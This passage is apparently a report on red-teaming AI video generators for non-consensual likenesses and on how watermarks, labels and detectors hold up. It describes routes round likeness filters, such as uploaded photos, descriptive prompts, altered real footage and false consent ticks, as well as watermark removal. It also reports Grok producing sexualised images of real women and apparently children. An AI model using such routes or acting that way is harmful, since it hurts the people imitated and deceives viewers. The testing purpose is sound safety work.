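The last remedy is to keep the generator from learning to depict harmful content. OpenAI removed the most explicit material from the first Sora's training data. But removal is rarely complete. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay and Semantic-Preserving Prompt Rewriting* (2024) found that image models could still produce nudity and violence after researchers had used methods meant to suppress them. Removal also doesn't help when the harm comes from combining ordinary things. Someone might upload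 pictures of two politicians and ask for a video of them hugging, but a developer can't remove hugs from the training data to prevent this, because a video generator has to be able to depict them.

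## Testing whether real people can be imitated without consent

A generated clip of a man admitting that he took bribes is ordinary drama if the man is fictional, but it could end a real judge's career if it uses his face and voice. A scan for nudity or violence can compare the frames with a written rule. A likeness check also requires knowing who the person is and whether they agreed to be imitated, and the frames don't contain either fact.

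A video can identify a person by face or voice, without any words. A chatbot can also write lies about someone, but it has to identify them in words, usually by name, which a filter can search for.

Testers should score recognition and consent separately, because a service can handle one and fail at the other. It might recognise every member of a government but not know which of them had agreed to appear in an advert, or it might keep perfect records of its users' permissions but fail to notice when someone uploads a stranger's photograph.

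| Route | What the service can check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A list of names | People who aren't on the list |
| Description | The meaning of the prompt, the finished face | The prompt contains no name |
| Photograph | Whether it shows a face, a list of known faces, the user's word | A private person's face is on no list |
| Real footage | The requested change, the finished clip | The face is supposed to be there |
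| Voice recording | A list of known voices | A transcript doesn't show whose voice it is |
| Opt-in likeness feature | A record of permissions | The record may be false or out of date |

### Names and descriptions

A tester can check the name route by running each prompt twice, once with the real name and once with an invented name and the same description. If both versions produce a similar generic man, the name added no likeness, and the tester should log the result as "tried and failed to draw it". Products differ widely on this route. In the TrajShield tests, prompts about public figures succeeded between 16% and 92% of the time, depending on the system.

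The permitted prompts should include some involving people who share a famous person's name. A filter that blocks an actor's name may also stop a namesake from making a birthday video with that name on the cake.

A prompt that mentions "the current French president" identifies one man as clearly as his name would. Vaguer descriptions can produce a real person's likeness by accident. Someone who asks for "a famous football manager" may have nobody particular in mind, but a model trained on sports footage could generate a face that fans recognize. Testers can check for this by running prompts that mention only a job, then comparing the faces with photographs of well-known people who do that job.

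### Uploaded photographs, and Grok in January 2026

ByteDance blocked uploads with real faces when it relaunched Seedance 2.0 in March 2026. According to *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), OpenAI let Sora users animate photographs of friends and family if they declared that the people shown had consented. It applied stricter limits to those clips than to clips of people who had enrolled their own likeness.

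Testers should check ByteDance's rule for recall, using photographs of volunteers, and for false alarms, using paintings, statues and generated faces. Under OpenAI's rule, a user can tick the box even if the statement is untrue. To find out how much harm a dishonest user could then do, testers should tick the box and try the scenes that the stricter limits are meant to block.

Testers should also check what happens when only some of the uploaded files fail the face check. Suppose a user gives Seedance 2.5 its maximum of 30 images, all photographs of the same stranger, and the check catches 98% of faces, with each error independent of the others. If the service rejects the whole request when it detects a single face, the user has almost no chance of getting a photograph through. If it drops only the flagged files and uses the rest, at least one photograph gets through 45% of the time. In practice,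 the errors would be related because the face is the same, so the gap between the two approaches would be smaller.

xAI's chatbot Grok showed what can happen when this route is almost unguarded. Around the new year, users of the social network X replied to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress them, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. From that sample it estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

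The figure for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could move it by a fifth in either direction. The group also didn't examine the prompts, so its figure of three million includes an unknown number of invented people and is not a count of victims. Even if only a small fraction of the images showed real people, the number would still be very large.

X first limited the feature on its network to paying users, which made abusers easier to trace but did not establish whether the people pictured had consented. It then said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations in January.

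In July, Axios reported that a lawsuit accusing Grok of creating deepfake child abuse material was still under way. Peter Garraghan of Mindgard told Axios that testers could adapt his company's Grok prompt to imitate real people, but this was a prediction. The images Mindgard had described didn't depend on anyone's likeness.

These were mostly still images, but they matter for video because many generators accept a still as the first frame. A service that blocks a sexual clip made from an ordinary photograph might still animate a picture that another tool has already altered. Testers can lawfully check whether a service treats the face in an altered picture as a real person's by using a harmless edit, such as a volunteer's photograph changed to show a different coat.

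### Real footage and cloned voices

In October 2026, Copyleaks, which sells tools for detecting AI-generated content, found TikTok videos that showed police officers kissing and groping people they were arresting. *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the arrests were real and that the footage appears to have come from reality television. Someone had used AI to add the sexual contact and put the altered part before the longer genuine recording, apparently to keep people watching.

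These clips show the right people in the right place, so checking who appears in them would not have revealed that the action was false. The genuine footage that follows also makes the fake opening more believable. Some of the videos were labeled as containing AI-generated content and intended for entertainment, but a label doesn't mean the people shown consented. TikTok removed the examples that Dupré pointed out.

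A tester can film two volunteers acting out an arrest, then ask the service to change the footage. The requests range from harmless changes, such as different weather or a different uniform, to abusive ones, such as an added insult or shove. Both volunteers have to agree to each change in advance, and sexual changes need the separate consent described earlier. The results show which changes the service refuses. They may also show that it blocks a change to the person who speaks most but allows the same change to the person in the background.

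Editing a video to change what someone says is even harder to detect visually, because little besides the mouth has to change. Google DeepMind withheld this ability when it launched Gemini Omni Flash, so testers should repeat the test whenever the restriction changes. Until then, a failed attempt shows that the restriction works, but not how well filters would block these edits without it.

Voices need to be tested separately from faces. OpenAI scanned transcripts of the speech Sora generated. A transcript can show that a speaker confesses to a crime, but not that the voice sounds like a particular judge. OpenAI also blocked attempts to generate music that imitated living artists, and acknowledged that "perfect protections are difficult" for audio. A tester should combine a volunteer's voice with an invented face, because a service that checks only faces would allow the clip.

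### Public figures, private people, the dead and children

A developer can check every clip against the faces of a few thousand famous people. It can't do this for everyone else without collecting the whole population's faces, which would threaten privacy much more than the imitation it was trying to prevent. A high block rate for famous people is therefore almost no evidence of how well a service protects people who aren't famous.

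The tools for finding fakes after publication have the same bias. In November 2026, TikTok launched a feature that lets politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI-generated content that uses their image without consent, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). The people in the arrest videos had appeared on television, but they probably weren't prominent enough to qualify.

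Private people depend on rules that apply to every face, such as a ban on real faces in uploads. A tester should therefore report separate results for famous and unknown volunteers. If the service blocks imitations of the famous volunteers more often, it is probably relying on a list of famous people.

The dead can't consent or complain, so a developer has to decide whether their families can consent or complain for them. In October 2025, OpenAI paused Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful clips. But a ban on depicting anyone who has died would rule out most historical documentaries. The tester can check whether the service follows its own policy consistently, including for people who died recently and for private people whose relatives have asked for a block.

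Tests of the protections for children should not use any real child's likeness. OpenAI applied its strictest moderation to photographs of children and "young-looking persons", so adult volunteers who look young can test whether those limits take effect, in scenes that would be harmless at any age. A parent's signed consent would permit a family video, but it shouldn't permit anything that the service forbids for children.

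### Opt-in likeness features

Sora had an unusually detailed permission system before it closed in April 2026. Users could record their appearance and voice as a "character" and choose who could use it. They could withdraw access at any time and see every video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts. An optional setting limited major changes to their appearance and blocked embarrassing situations. OpenAI also tried to block videos of public figures unless they had created a character themselves.

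Such a feature can fail when someone enrols, when someone uses the likeness, or when the owner withdraws permission. None of these stages has a close counterpart in an ordinary chatbot test, where the tester sends a prompt and scores the answer.

**Enrolment by someone else.** One volunteer tries to enrol as another, who has agreed to this, using only material that a stranger could obtain. Success would be the most serious of the three failures, because the service would record the impostor as the owner of the face. Every later check would then favour the impostor, and the service might refuse the real person. Testers should also measure how often the service turns away people who enrol honestly, including those who have changed their hair, have a speech impairment or can't perform a requested movement.

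**Use beyond the permission.** Suppose that Ana lets Ben, but not Carl, put her in videos, and turns on the setting against embarrassing scenes. Four requests cover the basic cases:

| | Ordinary scene | Embarrassing scene |
|---|---|---|
| Ben asks | Should work | Should fail |
| Carl asks | Should fail | Should fail |

The less obvious cases involve later edits and additional people. Carl might revise a video that Ben was allowed to make, which a service would miss if it checks permissions only when it creates a new clip. Ben might also ask for a scene with Ana and Dina when Dina has given no permission. A service that checks only the first person in the prompt would miss this.

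To test revocation, the tester has Ana withdraw Ben's access and times how long the withdrawal takes to have an effect. Ben then tries to make a new clip, finish a draft, extend an old clip and revise a published one. The tester should also submit a request just before the withdrawal, so that the clip finishes just after it. OpenAI let people delete Sora videos that featured them, but no service can recall a copy that someone has downloaded. The tester should report which copies revocation affects, since users may assume it covers them all.

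### Seedance from February to August 2026

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 in China in the second week of February 2026. The technology site TechSpot reported that within days, the Irish director Ruairí Robinson posted a clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop, which he said had taken a two-line prompt. The OECD's *Hollywood Outrage Over AI-Generated Video Using Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt's Likenesses*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records the clip as using both men's likenesses and voices without consent. An AI system wrote the entry and at one point misnamed the generator "Synthesia 2.0", so counts of incidents by product that rely on such databases should be checked against the original reports.

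On 20 February, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over Seedance 2.0. It was the MPA's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). ByteDance promised stronger safeguards but didn't explain what it would change, and the MPA asked for clearer measures that others could verify, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). In March, two US senators asked ByteDance to shut the model down. *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, from the Office of Senator Blackburn, cited "personal likeness protections" among the rights at stake.

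ByteDance's first concrete step was to stop accepting real people's faces as reference material, according to the news site ForkLog. This stopped users from imitating someone by uploading a photograph. But if Robinson supplied only two lines of text, the model had already learned both actors' faces from its training data, and a ban on uploads would not have prevented his clip. A tester checking this fix also has to try prompts that name or describe a real person.

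In March, The Decoder reported that paying users in China were complaining about the new filters blocking harmless prompts, while ByteDance delayed the global launch to add more safeguards. ByteDance relaunched the model later that month in its video editor CapCut, initially for paying users in seven countries, not including the United States. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that an outside red-teaming company had helped strengthen the model. CapCut blocked uploads with real faces and also blocked the unauthorised use of copyrighted characters.

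ByteDance didn't say how many attacks the outside company tried or how many worked. The Next Web mentions other tests in which the filters still let through "likeness-adjacent" characters, who evoke a real person without exactly reproducing them, but it doesn't name the testers or give any counts. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it was also unclear whether CapCut's protections covered companies that used the model through other firms' APIs. A tester would have to check each of those APIs separately.

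Seedance 2.5 followed on 31 July. On 17 August, the MPA and ByteDance announced an agreement on safeguards, months after the MPA's letter, according to Knapp's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (2026). PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reports that ByteDance had built the protections into its July releases. The MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, called the protections "meaningful guardrails" and said the two sides would keep strengthening them. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) likewise relies on the MPA's word that ByteDance acted on its feedback.

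That is better evidence than a promise from ByteDance alone, because the MPA had been its most prominent critic. But by August the MPA was also a party to the agreement and had an interest in presenting it as a success.

Deadline, a Hollywood news outlet, also reported in August on research that found Seedance 2.5 "successfully blocking" attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a one-sentence summary of that story, doesn't include the research's sponsor, prompts or success rate, so the finding supports little more than the claim that some obvious requests no longer worked. Even if the model had blocked all 20 prompts in a test, for example, its true failure rate could still have been as high as 14%.

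Copying a person also differs from copying a film, because a studio that owns Darth Vader doesn't own Tom Cruise's face. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had complained separately about its members' likenesses. A model could block every studio character and still imitate an actor in an invented scene, or a private person whom no studio represents. The published accounts of the August agreement are mainly about intellectual property, so they contain little about private people.

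### Scoring resemblance

Testers need a rule for deciding when a clip shows a particular person. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported an expert's view that the Cruise and Pitt clip was imperfect but recognisable. For most harms, the right standard is whether the person is recognisable, since an imperfect fake can still ruin someone's reputation. Testers can measure this in three ways, each prone to different errors.

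People are much better at recognising faces they know than faces they have seen only in a photograph, so the best judges of a clip imitating a private volunteer are the volunteer's friends or colleagues. The tester should show them the clip and ask whether they recognise anyone, because asking "Is this Ana?" suggests the answer.

If no friends are available, strangers can try to pick the person in the clip from a line-up of six photographs. A judge who guesses has a one in six chance of being right. If 20 judges all guessed, eight or more would be right only about 1% of the time, so eight correct choices are good evidence of a resemblance. But the other five people in the line-up have to fit the prompt too. If the prompt asked for a bald man with a red beard and only one photograph shows one, the judges will pick him even if the face in the clip looks nothing like his.

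**Face matching.** Software turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that photographs of the same person get similar lists. It compares two lists, a and b, by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated faces usually score near 0. The tester sets a threshold and counts any higher score as a match. A low threshold produces false matches between people who look alike, and a high one causes the tester to miss the right person when the face is small, blurred, turned away or heavily made up.

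Raw scores are hard to interpret, so the tester should compare them with scores from real footage. In a hypothetical example, Ana's photograph scores 0.70 against genuine video of her and 0.15 against video of similar-looking women. A generated clip that scores 0.55 is then 73% of the way from the lower score to the higher one. The tester should also run the software on clips of invented people. If the software takes the best score from many frames, a false match becomes more likely, and these control clips will show how often one occurs.

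The size of the list matters even more when a developer uses face matching to block clips. At one false match per 1,000 comparisons, checking a face against a single volunteer's photograph is reliable, but checking it against 10,000 celebrities will match nearly every invented face to someone. To hold false alarms to 1% of faces, the developer would need about one false match per million comparisons, and the stricter threshold would miss more real celebrities, so developers can't protect more people just by adding names to the list. The filter will also block ordinary users who look like a film star.

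**Voice matching.** The same method works for voices, using embeddings of speech instead of faces. Short recordings, background music, and changes of language or emotion can cause errors. The software may also score two different speakers as similar because they used the same microphone or recorded in the same room. Friends may notice a favourite phrase or a habit of pausing that the software misses, but they may also recognise those habits in a voice that isn't a close copy.

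| Method | Typical false match | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | Expecting to see the person | Few judges, brief clip |
| Line-up of strangers | Other photographs don't fit the prompt | Unfamiliar face |
| Face matching | Lookalikes, many comparisons | Side view, blur, drawn or stylised face |
| Voice matching | Same recording conditions | Short speech, music, shouting |

When face-matching software and human reviewers disagree about whether a clip shows a real person, the reviewers' judgment should decide, because the harm comes from viewers recognizing the person. Software is most useful for sorting thousands of clips and choosing which ones people should review. But a caricature may defeat face matching completely even when every viewer recognizes the person, so the tester should also send reviewers a random sample of the clips the software didn't flag.

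### Recruiting people to imitate

Ethical testing requires the consent of the people being imitated, so volunteers can sign an agreement with the tester but give the service no permission to imitate them. The service then has the same information about them as it would about any stranger, and it should treat them as people who haven't consented.

Most of these tests can use ordinary scenes. If the rules forbid any unauthorised use of a real face, a clip of a volunteer making tea breaks them just as a clip of the volunteer robbing a bank does, and it would do far less harm if it leaked. Only services that allow some uses of an uploaded face need tests with unflattering scenes, and each volunteer should approve those scenes in writing.

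The group should vary in age, skin tone and sex, because face matching can be less accurate for some demographics. Pairs of siblings or lookalikes are useful for measuring false matches. The tester will also want a few public figures, some of whom may agree through an agent. A developer can check its filters against other famous names without generating anything.

The number of people matters more than the number of clips. A service that fails to protect one volunteer may fail in all ten of that volunteer's clips, so 30 people with ten clips each are not 300 independent tests. If the service protects all 30, the tester can be 95% confident only that it would fail for fewer than about one person in ten, which is still a high rate for a product with millions of users. Friends who act as judges should also give consent, knowing beforehand that they may see a fake of someone they care about.

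### Satire, news and licensed use

A service could get a perfect score on every test above by refusing to show any real person. But it would also refuse to make a cartoon of a president asleep at a summit, a reconstruction of a historic speech, or a younger version of an actor's face for a film, even if the actor had sold the right to use it.

Sora's rule let public figures decide whether to appear in generated videos. This works well for advertising but badly for satire, because few politicians would agree to be mocked, and the rule gives the most powerful people the same veto as everyone else. A chatbot can write a rude sketch about a prime minister without the prime minister's consent.

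The argument for letting people veto imitations of themselves is that a photorealistic clip can lose its caption and pass as a recording. This argument is strong for realistic clips of politicians saying things they never said, but weak for drawings or puppets. A reasonable rule would allow obvious caricatures of public figures, keep the ban on sexual ones, and require consent for anything that could pass as a recording. The rule would still limit satirists, since some good impressions depend on realism.

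News organisations may want to show a fake to explain it, or to alter genuine footage to hide a witness's face. A developer could give approved newsrooms wider access, much as Google Cloud does with its allowlist for photorealistic celebrities on Veo. The developer would then decide who counts as a journalist, and freelancers and small outlets would probably wait longest for approval.

Testers can measure how often a service blocks legitimate work by adding permitted requests to the test set: caricatures, documentaries, edits that protect someone's identity, and clips of actors who have signed contracts. They should report the share of these requests that the service blocks alongside its attack success rate. ByteDance's ban on real faces would probably block many of the clips of contracted actors, which matters because ByteDance Seed promotes the product for film and advertising.

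Testers also need to check that the service enforces a license's expiry date. An actor may license their face for one film until the end of the year, and a service that stores only "yes" or "no" can't enforce those limits. The tester can create a permission that expires in an hour, confirm that it works, and try again after it expires.

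## Testing whether generated video can still be recognised as generated

Some deceptive clips break no rule until someone posts them with a false caption, so filters let them through. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers", and said its provenance marks were meant to reduce the remaining risk. Google DeepMind uses SynthID for a similar purpose in Gemini Omni Flash. Since developers count these marks as a safeguard, testers should measure how often they work.

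*OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) shows how much a filter can let through. On 14 October 2025, two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news claims, asked Sora 2 for videos of 20 such claims that had recently spread online. Sora made 11 on the first attempt and five more after the analysts reworded the request up to twice. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts. The success rate was 80%, but with only 20 claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The figure also doesn't cover false news in general, because the analysts left out claims about named public officials, which Sora's rules blocked.

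### How the marks work

When a generator exports a clip, it can attach a C2PA manifest, a record of which tool made the file. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the video data changes. It puts the hash in the manifest and signs the manifest with the developer's private key. Anyone can then check the signature and the hash to confirm that the named company signed that record for that exact file.

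The exact match is also the weakness, because re-encoding a file, resizing it or taking a screenshot strips the manifest or makes it invalid (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*). Many platforms re-encode every upload.

Viewers can check a visible label, such as Sora's moving logo, without software, but they have to notice it and know what it means. Rubinson and Chomnalez found three Sora clips, supposedly of police detaining and pepper-spraying protesters, that drew millions of views in October 2025 with the logo still on them. Many users appeared to believe them. A label alone also proves little, because someone could discredit real footage by adding a fake one.

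An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the picture. An encoder adds the pattern and a matching decoder looks for it. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on the still-image version of its watermark, describes adding the mark after generation, so the method doesn't depend on a particular generator.

The detector needs a threshold for how many bits must match before it counts a clip as marked. If a mark carries 64 bits, each a 0 or a 1, unmarked footage would match about 32 of them by chance. Kazempourradi and colleagues set their threshold so that a false match would happen at most once in a million tries, assuming the bits read from unmarked footage behave like coin tosses. For 64 bits, that means at least 51 must match. Compression flips some of the bits in a marked clip, and if fewer than 51 are still correct, the detector misses the clip.

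Developers can also search their own records for a match to a video. OpenAI kept reverse-image and audio search tools that it said could trace videos to Sora "with high accuracy", but it published no figure and didn't explain the method. Such tools often compute a fingerprint from each clip's content and compare it with an archive of earlier fingerprints. This can still work after a watermark is gone, but false matches become more common as the archive grows. At one false match per 10 million comparisons, a search through a million clips would return a wrong match about 10% of the time.

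| Mark | What a positive result shows | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | A named company signed a record for this exact file | Someone re-encoded the file or took a screenshot |
| Visible label | Someone put a label on the clip | Cropping or editing |
| Invisible watermark | The clip, or part of it, probably passed through a tool that adds this mark | Heavy compression, cropping or filming a screen |
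| Internal search | The clip closely resembles one in the developer's archive | Heavy editing, or the developer kept no record |

None of these marks can show that footage is real. A clip without a mark may come from a camera, from a generator whose mark got lost, or from a tool that never adds one. Each company's detector also looks for only some marks. A detector that finds nothing should therefore report "no mark found", and testers should treat a report of "not AI" as a fault.

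### Following a clip from the generator to the viewer

The tester starts with harmless clips, since some will go on public platforms. The clips should come from every route the product offers for generating video, because the marks may differ between routes. For example, OpenAI said in March 2026 that "many" Sora outputs carried the moving logo, which implies that some didn't. Before any other test, the tester confirms that each mark is readable in the original file.

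The tester next subjects clips to the ordinary handling they get online. They compress the clips at several strengths, crop them from widescreen to vertical, trim them to a few seconds, change the frame rate, film them playing on a screen, send them through messaging apps, and upload them to platforms and download them again. The tester should report a separate result for each step and for realistic combinations, since a clip may go through several steps before most people see it. Some test clips should join a generated opening to genuine footage, as in the altered arrest videos, to test whether the detector finds a mark that covers only part of the file.

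Real footage has to go through the same steps as the generated clips. If the tester compresses only the generated clips, a detector may score well by recognising compression. Real footage is easy to get, so the tester can use a lot of it. If none of 3,000 real clips sets off the detector, the tester can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.1%. The tests should run on the same type of hardware as the live service. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that some watermark bits changed between two common types of processor because the software converted colours differently on each.

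For each upload, the tester logs whether the file still contains the mark, whether the platform shows a label and where the label appears. People who don't know the purpose of the test then watch the clip in the ordinary app and report what they noticed. Losses at each stage compound. Suppose that 95% of clips leave the generator with a readable mark, 80% of those keep it through the upload, the platform labels 70% of those and half of viewers notice the label. Only about 27% of viewings would then end with the viewer knowing that the clip was generated.

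The results should include a separate rate for marks lost to deliberate removal. Rubinson and Chomnalez report that a free online tool removed Sora's visible mark in about four minutes and left slight blurring. Invisible marks are harder to remove, but Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that attackers can remove some kinds. A developer can have specialists measure how many clips lose their marks and how much picture quality drops, then publish those figures without describing the removal method.

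### What ordinary handling does to watermarks

Codecs, the programs that compress video, save space by discarding detail that viewers rarely notice, and many watermarks are hidden in that detail. *COVER* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark designed to survive compression and tests it on 500 generated clips with four codecs at 12 settings. The method recovered 93.7% of the watermark's bits on average and 73.7% at the worst setting, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The strongest earlier method averaged about 91%.

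In the 64-bit example, 93.7% is about 60 correct bits, which passes easily, but 73.7% is about 47, which usually fails. The average can be good even when most marks are unreadable at one setting, so testers should also report the worst setting. The clips were only 256 by 256 pixels and 16 frames long, and the researchers didn't test cropping.

Surviving one kind of change to a video is weak evidence that a watermark will survive another. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) reports a test on only three clips in which the watermark survived moderate compression, a halved resolution and a change from 30 to 24 frames a second, but the decoder did little better than guessing after cropping. The paper also describes a variant that withstood cropping but failed when the frame rate changed.

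There is less independent evidence on the marks in commercial use. The European Broadcasting Union surveyed public detectors after the summer of 2026 and reported that SynthID's detector failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated image (EBU, 2026). Reuters found in July that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. OpenAI has also adopted SynthID, but its public detector accepted only images and audio, not video.

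On 12 August 2026, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS published an audit of 13 companies with AI generators. Seven had no dedicated public detector. Across 243 tests, only one of the other six companies' detectors recognised every image made with that company's own tool. Google DeepMind's May card for Omni Flash gives no detection rate for its SynthID watermark, so outsiders still can't tell how often the watermark survives on Google's videos.

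Detectors also need testing for false alarms. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the standard detector for TrustMark, an open image watermark, on images that had never carried it. Depending on the version, the detector reported a mark on 5.9% to 15.3% of them. They recommend checking for the specific message a mark should contain, since random patterns will rarely match it.

### Whether platforms keep and show the labels

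A mark that survives an upload helps viewers only if the platform tells them about it. According to *Platform Transparency Falters* (2025), the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight social platforms in late 2025, and only YouTube disclosed that it was AI-generated, in a notice that was hard to find.

In a larger audit, published on 23 October 2025, Indicator made 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled clips from its in-app tool but no other AI videos.

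Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and published the results on 18 March 2026.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The results depended on the tool that made the file, the platform and the device used for the upload, so a tester who posts everything from one laptop may get a misleading figure.

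Some failures began with the generator. Meta, for example, didn't seem to attach C2PA metadata to content from its own AI site. When a generator did attach metadata, labelling could work well. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. Other failures happened at the last step, when platforms should have shown users a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

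The March figure for YouTube is out of date. On 27 May 2026, YouTube began automatically detecting and labelling realistic AI video, according to the marketing company Passionfruit (2026). That change could raise the share of generated videos with labels, but it could also put labels on real footage, so the next audit should include real videos to check for this error.

### Whether people and software can tell without a mark

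If a mark is lost, viewers have to judge the clip for themselves. Four recent studies suggest that they do this badly.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each person watched 18 silent clips of everyday health, nature and entertainment scenes, half real and half from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. People judged 62.5% of the clips correctly. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) tested 87 people on 36 silent clips, and they recognised only 43% of the Veo 3 clips made from text as generated. That figure is based on only six clips.

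The 2026 studies used harder material. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine generators the first frame of real footage from wars, disasters and other crises and had each one continue the scene. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected clips of one person speaking to a camera or in an interview, including 2,420 made by seven models.

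| Study | Material | Generated clips recognised | Real clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, tested November 2025 | Everyday scenes | 62.5% correct overall | 62.5% correct overall |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, December 2025 | Film, history, nature | 43% (Veo 3 from text) | 64% |
| Liang and colleagues, August 2026 | Crises | 52.9% (commercial models) | Not compared here |
| Shykula and colleagues, September 2026 | People speaking | 52.6% | 76.0% |

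In the crisis study, reviewers recognised 68.6% of clips from open models as generated, but only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0 and 45.1% of those from Kling. All of these studies used models that developers have since replaced, so current clips may be even harder to recognise.

Viewers also mistake real footage for generated video. In Sarfraz and colleagues' study, they recognised only 48% of the real nature clips. Overall, though, they answered "real" slightly more often than "AI-generated", because they called AI clips real about 43% of the time and real clips AI-generated 36% of the time. These averages don't support the paper's claim of a general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic.

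Xue and colleagues also compared people's confidence with their results. On average, people predicted their own scores almost perfectly, but they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high against others. Those who were overconfident in their judgments were more willing to share the clips. The study can't show that overconfidence causes sharing, and it measured what people said they would share, not what they actually shared.

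**Automatic detectors** look for statistical traces of generation and don't need a mark. Researchers often measure them by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random generated clip as more likely to be generated than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors that had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier public datasets. On the crisis clips, their average AUC for each generator fell to between 43.9% and 57.3%. Detectors based on language models that other researchers had trained for this task caught 46.0% of the generated clips, but only 1.4% after simulated sharing on social media.

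*Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports a better result, a detector whose average AUC stayed above 92% at the strongest of three ordinary compression settings. But one of its two compression tests used clips from Veo 2 and other older generators, and the crisis study suggests that success on familiar clips often doesn't carry over to new ones. The effect of compression also varies by dataset. In *SynthForensics* (2026), heavy compression cut the average AUC of 15 detectors from 68.4% to 45.4% on one dataset, but only from 68.9% to 61.1% on another. A tester should therefore try a detector on recent clips from the product being tested, after they have been through real platforms.

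**Chatbots.** Many people now ask a chatbot whether a clip is real. In *AI Fools Itself*, written for NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked chatbots two questions about each of 20 Sora videos of false news claims. The table shows how often each chatbot failed to say that a video was AI-generated.

| Chatbot, January 2026 | Visible mark removed | Visible mark present |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
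| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

The chatbots recognised far more videos as generated when the visible mark was present, though Grok once took it for the logo of a broadcaster called "Sora News". Refusals to answer counted as failures, which seems fair because a refusal doesn't help the user. A bigger limitation is that every video was fake, so the test can't show how often these chatbots wrongly dismiss real footage. The chatbots also rarely told users that they couldn't detect AI content, doing so in at most 13% of tests.

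Gemini did better with Google's own marks. It recognised all five Google-generated images after NewsGuard had removed their visible marks, though five successes are consistent with a true recognition rate as low as 55%.

### Why most of a good detector's flags can be wrong

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls when generated videos are rare. Suppose 1% of the videos uploaded to a platform are generated, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of real videos. Out of 10,000 uploads, it flags 95 of the 100 generated videos and 198 of the 9,900 real ones, so only about a third of its flags are correct.

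In general, if p is the share of uploads that are generated, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

| Detector | Generated uploads | Recall | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1% | 95% | 2% | 32% |
| Same detector, more generated uploads | 10% | 95% | 2% | 84% |
| Fewer false alarms | 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |
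| People, at the rates in Shykula and colleagues | 1% | 52.6% | 24% | 2% |
| Watermark that often gets lost | 1% | 60% | 0.0001% | Over 99.9% |

The last row is the best argument for watermarks. Even if a mark survives on only 60% of generated clips, a platform can trust nearly every match and could label those clips automatically, provided that the false-alarm rate really is one in a million. Flags from the 2% detector should go to a human reviewer first, because wrongly labelling genuine footage of a crime as generated would help the perpetrator deny that it happened.

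### What the law requires in December 2026

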